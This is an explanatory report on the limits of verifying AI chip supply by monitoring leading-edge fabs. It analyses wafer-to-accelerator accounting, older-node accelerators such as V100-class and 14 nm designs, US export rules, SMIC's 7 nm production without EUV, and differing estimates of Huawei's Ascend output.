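# How Much AI Compute Leading-Edge Fab Monitoring Can Miss

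## How fab output is used to count AI chips

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it is in accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI training and inference (running a finished model). Only a few fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, can make the most capable accelerators, so several proposals for verifying international agreements on AI begin with those fabs. Verifiers can roughly estimate how much AI compute exists from the number of accelerators the fabs produce, then ask each state to show where its share is. Estimating or verifying the chip supply this way is called fab monitoring.

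An analyst advising on such an agreement has to estimate how much AI compute a state could hold that a count of leading-edge fabs would miss. The amount matters because a few dozen uncounted chips would make little difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, sets its line of concern at thousands of high-end chips running for months. Under its approach, the verifier has to check the AI work that a state declares and also establish that there are no hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips large enough for a violation. Hidden compute is working compute that the verifier has not counted or cannot locate.

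### From wafer to data center

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators and order wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across, from a fab. For the newest chips, that fab nearly always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The fab prints many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, and each copy is called a die once it is cut out. The fab uses a particular process node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometers (nm). Smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips. According to the *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, one wafer gives dozens of usable accelerator dies, and 50 to 85 percent of dies at advanced nodes typically pass their tests. Large dies fail more often than small ones.

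Testing and cutting take one to four weeks. The good dies then go to a packaging plant, where a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) places them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of silicon wiring. HBM feeds data to the logic die at high speed, which requires denser connections than conventional packaging can make. Packaging, final assembly and testing together take about eight weeks, and if a package fails, its die and memory are lost. Server makers mount the finished accelerators in servers, which data center operators then install. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about ten weeks after the fab completes its logic wafer.

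A fab count takes its reading near the start of this chain, as finished wafers leave the fab. The conversion from wafers to chips is a multiplication:

accelerators = AI wafers × accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies or packages that work, and outsiders have to guess at it. Suppose a fab ships 10,000 AI wafers, each with room for 60 accelerators, and packaging succeeds 97 percent of the time. Even if outsiders know the wafer count exactly, the output would be 291,000 accelerators at a die yield of 50 percent and about 495,000 at 85 percent.

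A harder problem is knowing which wafers carry AI chips, since leading-edge fabs also make processors for phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four big American accelerator designers at only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, but 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS capacity once TSMC had expanded it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Supply Chain Constraints* gives slightly different figures, with 12 percent of the logic dies in 2025 and over 90 percent of both packaging and HBM. If 11 wafers in 100 carry AI chips, moving one more wafer in 100 from phone processors to accelerators raises AI output by about 9 percent without changing the wafer total. So the verifier needs to know the design on each wafer or take further readings at the packaging plants and memory makers, where AI chips dominate. The verifier can also compare the wafer,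 packaging and memory readings, because most accelerators need logic, HBM and advanced packaging in known proportions.

### What counts as an AI chip

No proposal defines AI chips cleanly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the widest definition. Its "advanced computer chips" are all chips made at 28 nm or better. AI chips are the subset designed mainly for AI, though other hardware can be added if owners could effectively repurpose it. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates the two groups, so they base the main obligation on quantity. Any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility.

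*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the criteria of the US export controls, which cover a chip based on its total performance, its performance density, or whether its maker markets it for data centers. US officials have already had to revise these criteria once, after the first definition proved hard to keep robust as chips changed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of verification measures, covers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer graphics chips for further research.

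These choices matter because fab counts usually cover less than the definitions do. Epoch AI's component data, for instance, cover 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, while the treaty draft's threshold is 28 nm. A state could build accelerators on several older nodes in between, though they would be slower or less efficient.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the processing speed of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues use 16-bit operations instead, of which an H100 performs 989 trillion per second. They also express chip speed as "total processing performance", which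 multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, giving 989 × 16 = 15,824 for an H100. The 8-bit and 16-bit methods mostly agree because a chip's peak speed usually halves when the numbers are twice as long.

H100e compares chips fairly on raw arithmetic but much less fairly on inference, which also depends heavily on memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its limits on arithmetic power in October 2023, and gave it very fast memory but about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to only some 224,000 H100e, but argues that the H20 may beat the H100 at serving models. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. An analyst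 can use H100e with some confidence to assess the risk of a secret training run, but it is likely to understate what chips like the H20 could contribute to a large secret deployment.

### Why count at the fabs

Counting AI chips from fab output is attractive because few firms are involved at each step of production. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC holds roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make HBM. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest features in one exposure. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips is feasible today, and that if tracking failed, governments could halt production at the handful of plants involved. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge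 AI chips. They think tracking EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years, unless another route to useful chips opens up.

Instead of counting chips, a verifier could look for data centers using satellite images and electricity records. Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on this, mainly because of distributed training, in which several separate sites work on one model. If 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each can together do the work of one site with 100,000, a state willing to lose some efficiency does not need to build anything conspicuous. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centers already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Chips also do more work per watt each year, so the same amount of compute becomes harder to detect over time.

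They add that data centers are the wrong thing to regulate. More than 80 percent of data center power went to non-AI work in 2024, and some data centers house classified government networks that no state would want to open to foreigners. The AI boom has presumably lowered that percentage since then, but the secrecy problem remains. The remaining argument is that chips, unlike data centers, come from only a few places because their supply chain is concentrated.

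The strength of this argument depends on how much compute is dangerous. Scher and Thiergart accept that looking for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips mattered. They argue for tracking chips because they expect much smaller clusters to matter, as better algorithms and distributed training keep reducing the compute a violator needs in one place. The argument is also much stronger for new chips than for old ones, because millions of accelerators had already left the fabs when they wrote, and they knew of no central record of where those chips went. Finding them requires sales records, intelligence work and searches for data centers, which is partly why they recommend both approaches.

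### Outside estimates and agreed access

There are two ways to count a fab's output. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, which needs no help from the state being monitored, from cooperative verification, in which that state takes part and tries to show that it complies.

Epoch AI estimates wafer and chip output from public information. TSMC reports its revenue for each node every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers, or about 400,000 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and the two estimates differed by 6 to 13 percent in the three earlier quarters of the year. For finished chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices. Nvidia's chief executive later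 said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The total was nearly right, but the Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low. Because Blackwell chips are much faster, the error in total compute is larger than the error in total units.

Epoch AI's estimates are impressive for studying the industry, but a verifier needs more accurate figures. The top of most of its 90 percent confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. Cumulative capacity worldwide had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* came out in January 2026, so even a 10 percent error would be 1.5 million H100e. The stock has grown quickly since then, with shipments of Google's TPUs alone reaching 2 million H100e in the third quarter of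 2026. Sales figures also leave out unsold chips, such as the roughly 700,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025.

With agreed access, inspectors could use production records instead of guesses. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists on-site inspections that could confirm that a fab is keeping to a cap on the number of chips or making only authorized designs. It also lists surveillance for new fabs and controls on EUV machines and raw wafers. The treaty draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues goes further by monitoring chips from the fabrication of logic and HBM through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any plant where tracking is not feasible would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could read die yields and designs from the fab's production records. Once chips leave the fab, a chain of custody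 (a record of who holds each batch at every handover) would link each chip to a location.

This kind of access is hard to negotiate, and what inspectors find still has to be interpreted. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a missile plant and sometimes x-ray them, but a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. Most of the fabs in question are in Taiwan, whose status complicates its signing a treaty. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement that lets international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

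*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors in the early decades concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspections were strengthened only after Iraq nearly built a weapon while under inspection, and the stronger system has had no known major failure. Similarly, full access to TSMC would give an excellent figure for TSMC's output but would not reveal anything about an undeclared fab.

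### The accounting identity

The whole problem fits in two lines of bookkeeping, with every quantity in H100e:

compute in existence = opening stock + all production since − retirements

hidden compute = compute in existence − compute counted and located

The opening stock is everything that existed on the day the agreement took effect. The treaty draft gives each state 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters and requires updates at least every 90 days. A state can leave chips off the first register, and it can also hold dies and HBM not yet packaged into chips. A die printed before the start date and packaged afterwards appears neither in a register of chips nor in a count of new wafers, so only monitoring at the packaging plant would detect it.

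Production since that day includes the output of every fab, but a count of leading-edge fabs omits accelerators made on older nodes or on domestic production lines closed to inspectors. It may also omit gaming chips, which are made in monitored fabs but fall outside most definitions of an accelerator.

A state could also cheat by reporting chips as scrapped when they still work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues address this by counting broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Epoch AI avoids the problem in its totals by not subtracting retired chips.

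The last term, compute counted and located, shrinks whenever a chip the fab has recorded later goes missing through smuggling or resale to an untraceable owner.

An invented example shows how the gaps add up. A state declares 2 million H100e but has 2.1 million. Monitored fabs then supply it with 1 million more, and an undeclared domestic line makes 50,000. The state reports 300,000 as scrapped, of which 60,000 still work, and smugglers divert 40,000 of the new chips to unknown sites. Compute in existence is 2.1 + 1.05 − 0.24 = 2.91 million H100e. The verifier can locate 2 + 1 − 0.3 − 0.04 = 2.66 million. The other 250,000 H100e are hidden, even though the verifier counted the monitored fabs' output correctly.

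If new chips enter monitored facilities without leakage, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is possible, the search for hidden compute is needed only once, when the agreement begins. Any chips a state has already hidden by then become a smaller share of the total each year while production keeps growing. If the agreement halts production, those chips keep their share until they wear out.

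## What an AI accelerator built on an older node can do

The amount of compute missed by a fab count that stops at 5 nm depends on how much useful work older-node accelerators can do. The 16, 14 and 12 nm nodes matter most because fabs can make chips at these nodes with DUV lithography, without the EUV machines that China cannot buy, and because AI developers trained their largest models on such chips until about 2020.

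### What the older node costs a designer

An older node fits fewer transistors (the switches that do the arithmetic) into the same area. The number in a node's name no longer measures any feature of the chip, as Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (2023), so you can't use it to work out how many fewer. *Defying Moore* (*Communications of the ACM*) compares the nodes, with 12 nm set to 1. Delay is the time a circuit takes to switch.

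| Node | Area of the same circuit | Power | Delay | Cost per transistor | Price of a wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 nm | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.69 |
| 5 nm | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| 3 nm | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

At 12 nm, a circuit takes up about 4.5 times the area it would at 5 nm, draws 2.3 times the power and switches half as fast. A designer cannot compensate by making the die bigger, because lithography machines can expose only about 830 square millimeters at once and the H100 is already close to that limit. A 12 nm die of the same size would have about 4.5 times fewer circuits, each running at half the speed, so its peak arithmetic throughput would be about nine times lower.

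Real programs lose less than that, because a chip spends part of its time waiting for memory. *Defying Moore* sorts a program's running time into three shares: compute-heavy (r_c), bandwidth-heavy (r_bw) and latency-heavy (r_l). Each share has its own speedup, s, from moving to a newer node:

overall speedup = 1 / (r_c/s_c + r_bw/s_bw + r_l/s_l)

At 12 nm, a language model spends 64% of its running time on compute, 26% on work limited by memory bandwidth, and 10% on latency-heavy work. Moving to 3 nm makes compute 14.5 times faster (6.7 times the density and 2.165 times the speed), leaves memory bandwidth unchanged, and speeds up the latency-heavy work by roughly the square root of 6.7, or 2.6. Dividing each share by its speedup and adding the results gives about 0.34 of the original running time, so the whole program runs only 2.9 times faster. The same method gives a speedup of 2.6 for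 5 nm and 2.0 for 7 nm.

The article checks the method against real chips. In tests on BERT, an early language model, Nvidia's 7 nm A100 ran 2.1 times as fast as its 12 nm V100, and the formula predicted 2.3 times.

The assumption that both chips have the same memory is weak, because new accelerators usually get faster memory as well as a newer node. The V100 spent 72 percent of its BERT training time on compute-heavy work, 25 percent on bandwidth-heavy work and 3 percent on latency-heavy work. With those shares and unchanged memory, a 5 nm successor would be 2.9 times as fast. The H100's memory is 3.7 times as fast as the V100's, and including that in the formula raises the gap to about 6. So about half of the disadvantage of old hardware comes from its memory, which a designer can upgrade without changing node if someone will sell the parts.

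### Matching 100,000 H100s with V100s

Nvidia's V100 and H100 are convenient to compare because their dies are almost the same size, 815 and 814 square millimeters. The 300-watt version of the V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to its datasheet, and the 700-watt H100 performs 989 trillion. One H100 therefore matches about 7.9 V100s in 16-bit operations per second.

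| | H100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 791,000 |
| Total logic silicon | 81 m² | 645 m² |
| HBM stacks | 500,000 | 3.2 million |
| Power, chips alone | 70 MW | 237 MW |
| Total memory bandwidth | 335 PB/s | 712 PB/s |

The silicon is the easiest part to get. At 60 dies per wafer and yields of 50 to 85 percent, the V100s need 16,000 to 26,000 wafers and the H100s need 2,000 to 3,300. The V100 order is large for one customer, but a big fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month.

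Power is harder to hide. Including servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s need about 120 megawatts. If the overhead grows in proportion, the V100s need about 400 megawatts, which would be easy to notice at one site. Split across 40 sites, it would be 10 megawatts each.

The apparent worst penalty, more than six times as many HBM stacks, mostly reflects the V100's age. Its stacks are an early type that each deliver about a third of the bandwidth of the H100's. A new 12 nm chip could use newer stacks, and would then need roughly 500,000 of them to match the H100s' total bandwidth. An older node leaves the need for memory about the same, so a hidden 12 nm program with no hidden supply of HBM would have to buy from three companies that the verifier can watch.

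The V100s also have twice the total memory bandwidth, so they would be better at inference than expected from their FLOP count. They would be less suited to training, which would require coordinating eight times as many chips, some of which would always be waiting for others.

### Ways to make up for the node

Using more chips can make up for weaker ones, but only if fast links let them act as one machine. Chinese companies are putting much of their effort into linking chips this way. *China's AI sector pivots to system-level "super-nodes" as chip curbs bite* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the main theme of Shanghai's big AI conference in July was joining thousands of domestic processors into single systems, rather than improving individual chips.

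Lower-precision arithmetic helps too, because a multiplier for 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers. Most of the chips in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reach their best inference performance with 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers. Older chips often lack low-precision hardware. The V100, for example, has no special units for 8-bit matrix arithmetic, so its disadvantage against an H100 is much larger at 8 bits than at 16. A new chip built on the V100's node could include such units.

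Chip design may matter more than either. GPUs use area and energy on features that AI work does not need, and *Defying Moore* simulates a 12 nm design, Galileo, that removes them. One version, with 498 square millimeters of silicon and 200 watts, outperforms the 7 nm A100 by 2.5 times on inference and 2.2 times on training across a standard set of benchmarks. A larger version, at 830 square millimeters and 350 watts, reaches 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second and outperforms the H100 by 1.4 times on inference and 1.1 times on training.

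These results come from a simulator, and several choices favor Galileo. The comparison uses the 350-watt H100, which is about a quarter slower than the 700-watt version. The tests cover training on only one machine, so they leave out communication between machines. Galileo has 32 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. It also does worse than the H100 on BERT training, the benchmark closest to a modern language model. The article attributes this to the H100's automatic use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also support.

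Even after a generous discount, the simulated results suggest that a 12 nm chip can perform much better than the V100. About 168,000 of the larger Galileo chips would match the peak arithmetic performance of 100,000 H100s, using a total of 139 square meters of silicon. A state that designs a chip specifically for AI could plausibly get several times the V100's performance from the same fab.

### What real chips have done

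Companies have already trained capable models on 16 and 12 nm chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the largest language model of its day, on 12 nm V100s in 2020. Google's second and third TPUs were 16 nm chips, and the third performed 123 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost exactly as many as the V100. Google connected up to 1,024 of them in one system to train its own large models. Both companies used chips with HBM, and both had software teams that few states could match quickly.

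Groq, an American company, built a 14 nm inference chip that uses no HBM and instead stores the model in fast memory on the die. The chip performs 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second and has a memory bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, more than 20 times the H100's. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, so it needs about 300 Groq chips but fits on a single H100. A model with a trillion parameters at the same precision would need more than 4,000 Groq chips.

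Groq served large models to paying customers this way, at speeds that were hard to match with GPUs, so the approach is proven for inference. It is poorly suited to training, which also requires storing gradients and intermediate results that take up several times as much memory as the model.

Stacked memory could avoid both problems. The most ambitious proposal came in late 2025 from Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who suggested bonding 14 nm logic dies directly to 18 nm DRAM, ordinary computer memory, using only Chinese suppliers. TrendForce (2025) describes this as near-memory computing, in which the processor sits so close to the memory that data barely has to move. Wei claimed a speed of 120 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon*. Tom's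 Hardware called the design hypothetical and saw no evidence that anyone could build it.

Eight months later, Wei's company, Dongfang Suanxin, had turned it into a product, at least on paper. The company had worked quietly since 2024. Cao (2026), in *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls*, reports that it first spoke publicly in July 2026 and said its technology relied entirely on domestic suppliers. Its first chip, the DF1000, followed within two weeks. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia's future challenger?*, gives the company's figures: a 14 nm process, 520 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 6.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 900 gigabytes per second for links between chips. The DF1000 uses no HBM, yet it has almost twice the H100's memory bandwidth. It has a little over half the H100's arithmetic throughput, so about 190,000 DF1000s would match 100,000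 H100s on that measure.

These are all announced figures. The company expected to begin shipping by the end of 2026, and neither the performance nor the supply chain has been publicly tested. The claimed performance is believable, since the simulated 12 nm Galileo reaches a similar figure on one large die. The power draw and cost are much less clear. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, repeats the company's claim that direct bonding cuts power use, but a percentage saving is of little use to an analyst when the total is unknown.

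TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) reports that Wei conceded that stacking silicon layers often lowers yield and that poor access to advanced nodes ultimately limits performance. The company still plans to double performance with a second chip in late 2026 and again with a third in late 2027. It is unclear whether the first chip is meant for training. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) describes the next generation as the training chips, but also quotes Wei saying that the current ones "focus on the training level".

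If the DF1000 works as advertised, verifiers would lose one of their best cross-checks, HBM sales. They can use those sales to detect a 14 nm accelerator with HBM even when nobody inspects the fab that made it. Both leading-edge fab monitoring and HBM sales records would miss one that uses ordinary DRAM from a Chinese supplier.

### Whether cost rules it out

The standard argument that old nodes are uneconomic dates from 2020, when Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, modeled the cost of a chip at each node. CSET's *AI Chips* concludes that doing the same AI work with older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. The range is wide partly because it covers general-purpose chips as well as older AI chips.

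The model's chip costs for recent nodes are much closer together. CSET estimated that a wafer costs $9,346 at 7 nm and $16,988 at 5 nm, but that a large chip with the same number of transistors costs $233 at 7 nm and $238 at 5 nm. The chip costs are similar because the 5 nm wafer, at 1.8 times the price, yields about 1.8 times as many chips. Buyers of the 5 nm chip therefore save on electricity rather than on manufacturing.

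The newer estimates in *Defying Moore* show the same flattening. A transistor at 12 nm costs 1.9 times as much as one at 5 nm, and beyond 7 nm the price per transistor hardly falls. At CSET's price for a 5 nm wafer and the article's price ratio, a 12 nm wafer costs roughly $8,000. The wafers for 791,000 V100s would then cost $130 million to $210 million, while 100,000 H100s would have cost about $3 billion in 2025.

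The V100s draw about 290 megawatts more than the H100s, including overhead, which adds around $200 million a year in electricity costs at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Memory, packaging, servers and buildings for eight times as many chips would cost far more than the wafers, probably several billion dollars. A government that wants a secret AI program might accept costs that a company competing on price could not, so high cost is weak evidence that a state will not build on older nodes.

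### Which nodes US export rules reach

US export rules come closest to a working definition of a dangerous older-node chip, and a verifier could borrow from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addresses a problem that fab monitors share, which is that a fab cannot easily tell what a customer's chip is for. Customers may misstate a chip's performance, contracts can forbid the fab from analyzing the design file, and another company may package the dies into a more powerful product. The Bureau therefore chose two criteria that are easier to check, the node and the number of transistors.

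Since January 2025 a foundry has had to presume that any logic chip it makes at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a controlled AI chip. Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface as fins, and the big foundries adopted them at 16/14 nm. The presumption therefore covers the 12 nm node but not 28 nm, which uses flat (planar) transistors.

The rule makes an exception if the Bureau has approved or authorized the designer, if an approved packaging company vouches for the chip, or if the foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other listed countries and attests to its transistor count. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the packaged chip must have fewer than 30 billion transistors to pass the transistor test. If it has no HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later.

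Almost any single die made at 16 to 12 nm will pass that test. The V100 has 21 billion transistors on a die close to the maximum size, and Groq's chip, which is denser because most of it is memory, has about 27 billion. The limit only starts to restrict designers when they put several dies in one package.

Passing the transistor test only removes the presumption, and a chip still needs a license if its performance is over the limit. The October 2023 thresholds use total processing performance, on which an H100 scores 15,824 points. The top tier covers chips with at least 4,800 points, or with at least 1,600 points and a performance density (points per square millimeter) of at least 5.92. A lower tier covers chips with at least 2,400 points and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 points and a density of at least 3.2. The V100 scores 2,000 with a density of about 2.5, so it falls outside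 both tiers. Groq's chip scores 6,000 because of its 8-bit speed, and the DF1000 would score 8,320, so a 14 nm chip can pass the transistor test and still be well over the performance limit.

The performance density rule counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, so a designer can't lower a chip's density by adding a large piece of cheap 28 nm silicon, which is planar. A chip made entirely at 28 nm has no counted area and therefore no meaningful performance density. The only remaining test is the 4,800-point total, equal to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A single 28 nm die is unlikely to come near that, so the rules in effect don't restrict 28 nm accelerators.

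These restrictions bind only foundries that obey US law. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) describes Chinese accelerator companies moving toward domestic suppliers after the US tightened its rules again in November. As foreign foundries become stricter, more older-node production moves to fabs that a verifier cannot enter without an agreement.

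### Where hiding stops being practical

A violator does not need to match the newest chips, because the threshold for a violation is an absolute amount of compute. One example is 5,000 H100e, which is in the range of the "thousands of high-end chips" that worry Baker, Kulp and colleagues.

At 7 nm, the penalty is mild, and using the node would not reveal the program because SMIC, China's biggest foundry, already produces 7 nm chips. At 12 nm, the same compute takes about 40,000 V100-class chips, 800 to 1,300 wafers and some 20 megawatts, about as much power as one ordinary data center uses. A state could hide a program of that size, and a better chip design would make it easier to hide. The main obstacle is memory. Matching the H100s' bandwidth would take 25,000 modern HBM stacks, which the state would need to have stockpiled or made domestically. Reaching 100,000 H100e with V100-class chips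 would take about 400 megawatts in total, so power would become an obstacle too.

At 28 nm, power becomes the main constraint. TSMC advertised its 16 nm process as using 70 percent less power than its 28 nm process at the same speed, with about twice the density. If the V100's power use is scaled up accordingly, 28 nm chips providing 5,000 H100e would need roughly 70 to 90 megawatts, and 100,000 H100e would need around 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

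Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip from 2015, was also limited by its memory. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 75 watts, so 22 of them match an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic for less than three times the power. But it could only run inference, and it read its main memory at 34 gigabytes per second. The 22 chips together have about a fifth of one H100's memory bandwidth, far too little to serve a large language model well.

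So hidden training becomes impractical at about 28 nm, mainly because of power. At 16 to 12 nm, it is practical for a few thousand H100e and limited mainly by HBM. If a design as efficient as the simulated Galileo were built at 28 nm, it might need no more power than the V100 does at 12 nm, and the oldest practical node would then be a generation older. The treaty draft's 28 nm threshold allows some margin for that. A threshold at 5 nm, where Epoch AI's wafer counts stop, excludes all the nodes at which hiding is easiest.

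## Estimating output from China's own fabs

A count of TSMC's wafers leaves out accelerators made in Chinese fabs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. But a violation might need only 5,000 H100e, and a 1 percent error in the Huawei estimate would be enough to hide that many.

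### How SMIC prints 7 nm chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is about

line width = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at a realistic 0.28, they print lines 40 nm wide that repeat every 80 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm. EUV light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, can print that wiring in one exposure.

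SMIC gets around the limit with multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparse ones. The fab exposes every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, then coats it again and exposes the remaining lines. The tightest layers can take four exposures. Each exposure has to align with the last to within a few nanometers and adds more etching, cleaning and measuring, so the wafer is more likely to have a fatal defect.

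Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), that a Chinese fab uses roughly one and a half to two times as many hours of DUV machine time per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. A modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a fab without EUV has to double or quadruple the exposures on the dozen or so most critical layers. For SMIC's 5 nm process, which takes repeated exposure further, they cite costs 40 to 50 percent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 percent. A commercial foundry with access to EUV would not accept those costs and yields, but SMIC has no access to EUV and Huawei has been willing to pay.

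### What a purchased phone revealed in 2023

In October 2022 the US restricted sales of equipment for making logic chips at 16/14 nm and below, to keep Chinese fabs from advancing further. There was already evidence that SMIC had done so. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. But mining chips are small and simple, so many observers took it for a demonstration.

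Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone on August 29, 2023, without announcing who had made the processor. TechInsights bought one and reported within a week that SMIC had made the chip, the Kirin 9000S, on an improved 7 nm process. Three weeks after the launch, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a congressional committee that the US had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips at scale. Between 2023 and October 2026, Huawei shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026).

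The public learned of the mining chip about a year late and of the phone's chip several months late. A 7 nm wafer spends roughly three months in the fab, and testing, packaging and phone assembly add more time, so SMIC had presumably started volume production by the spring of 2023. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but Raimondo's testimony suggests they did not know the scale.

The teardown quickly showed that SMIC could make the chip, but examining one phone could not show how many SMIC was making. Teardowns also require a product that outsiders can buy, and a state would not sell the accelerators from a secret program.

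### Why the estimates disagree

The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's production capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the year's shipments at 805,000, and Epoch AI's estimate is almost the same.

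Part of the gap comes from what each figure counts. Kessler gave a capacity, while SemiAnalysis counted finished chips, many of which contained dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. If Kessler meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, the gap is much smaller. Patel and colleagues still consider 200,000 far too low, because SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity. They expected SMIC to make enough logic dies for nearly 1.5 million Ascends in 2025, almost twice as many as Huawei could finish with the HBM it had.

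Figures also change as people repeat them. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The SemiAnalysis report gives a similar range, 250,000 to 300,000, as its forecast for 2026 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone. In December 2025, a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) objected to the approval of Nvidia H200 sales to China, a decision that reportedly took into account estimates of "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026.

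| Who estimated | Year | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Ascend chips Huawei could make |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Finished chips |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished chips, many with TSMC dies |
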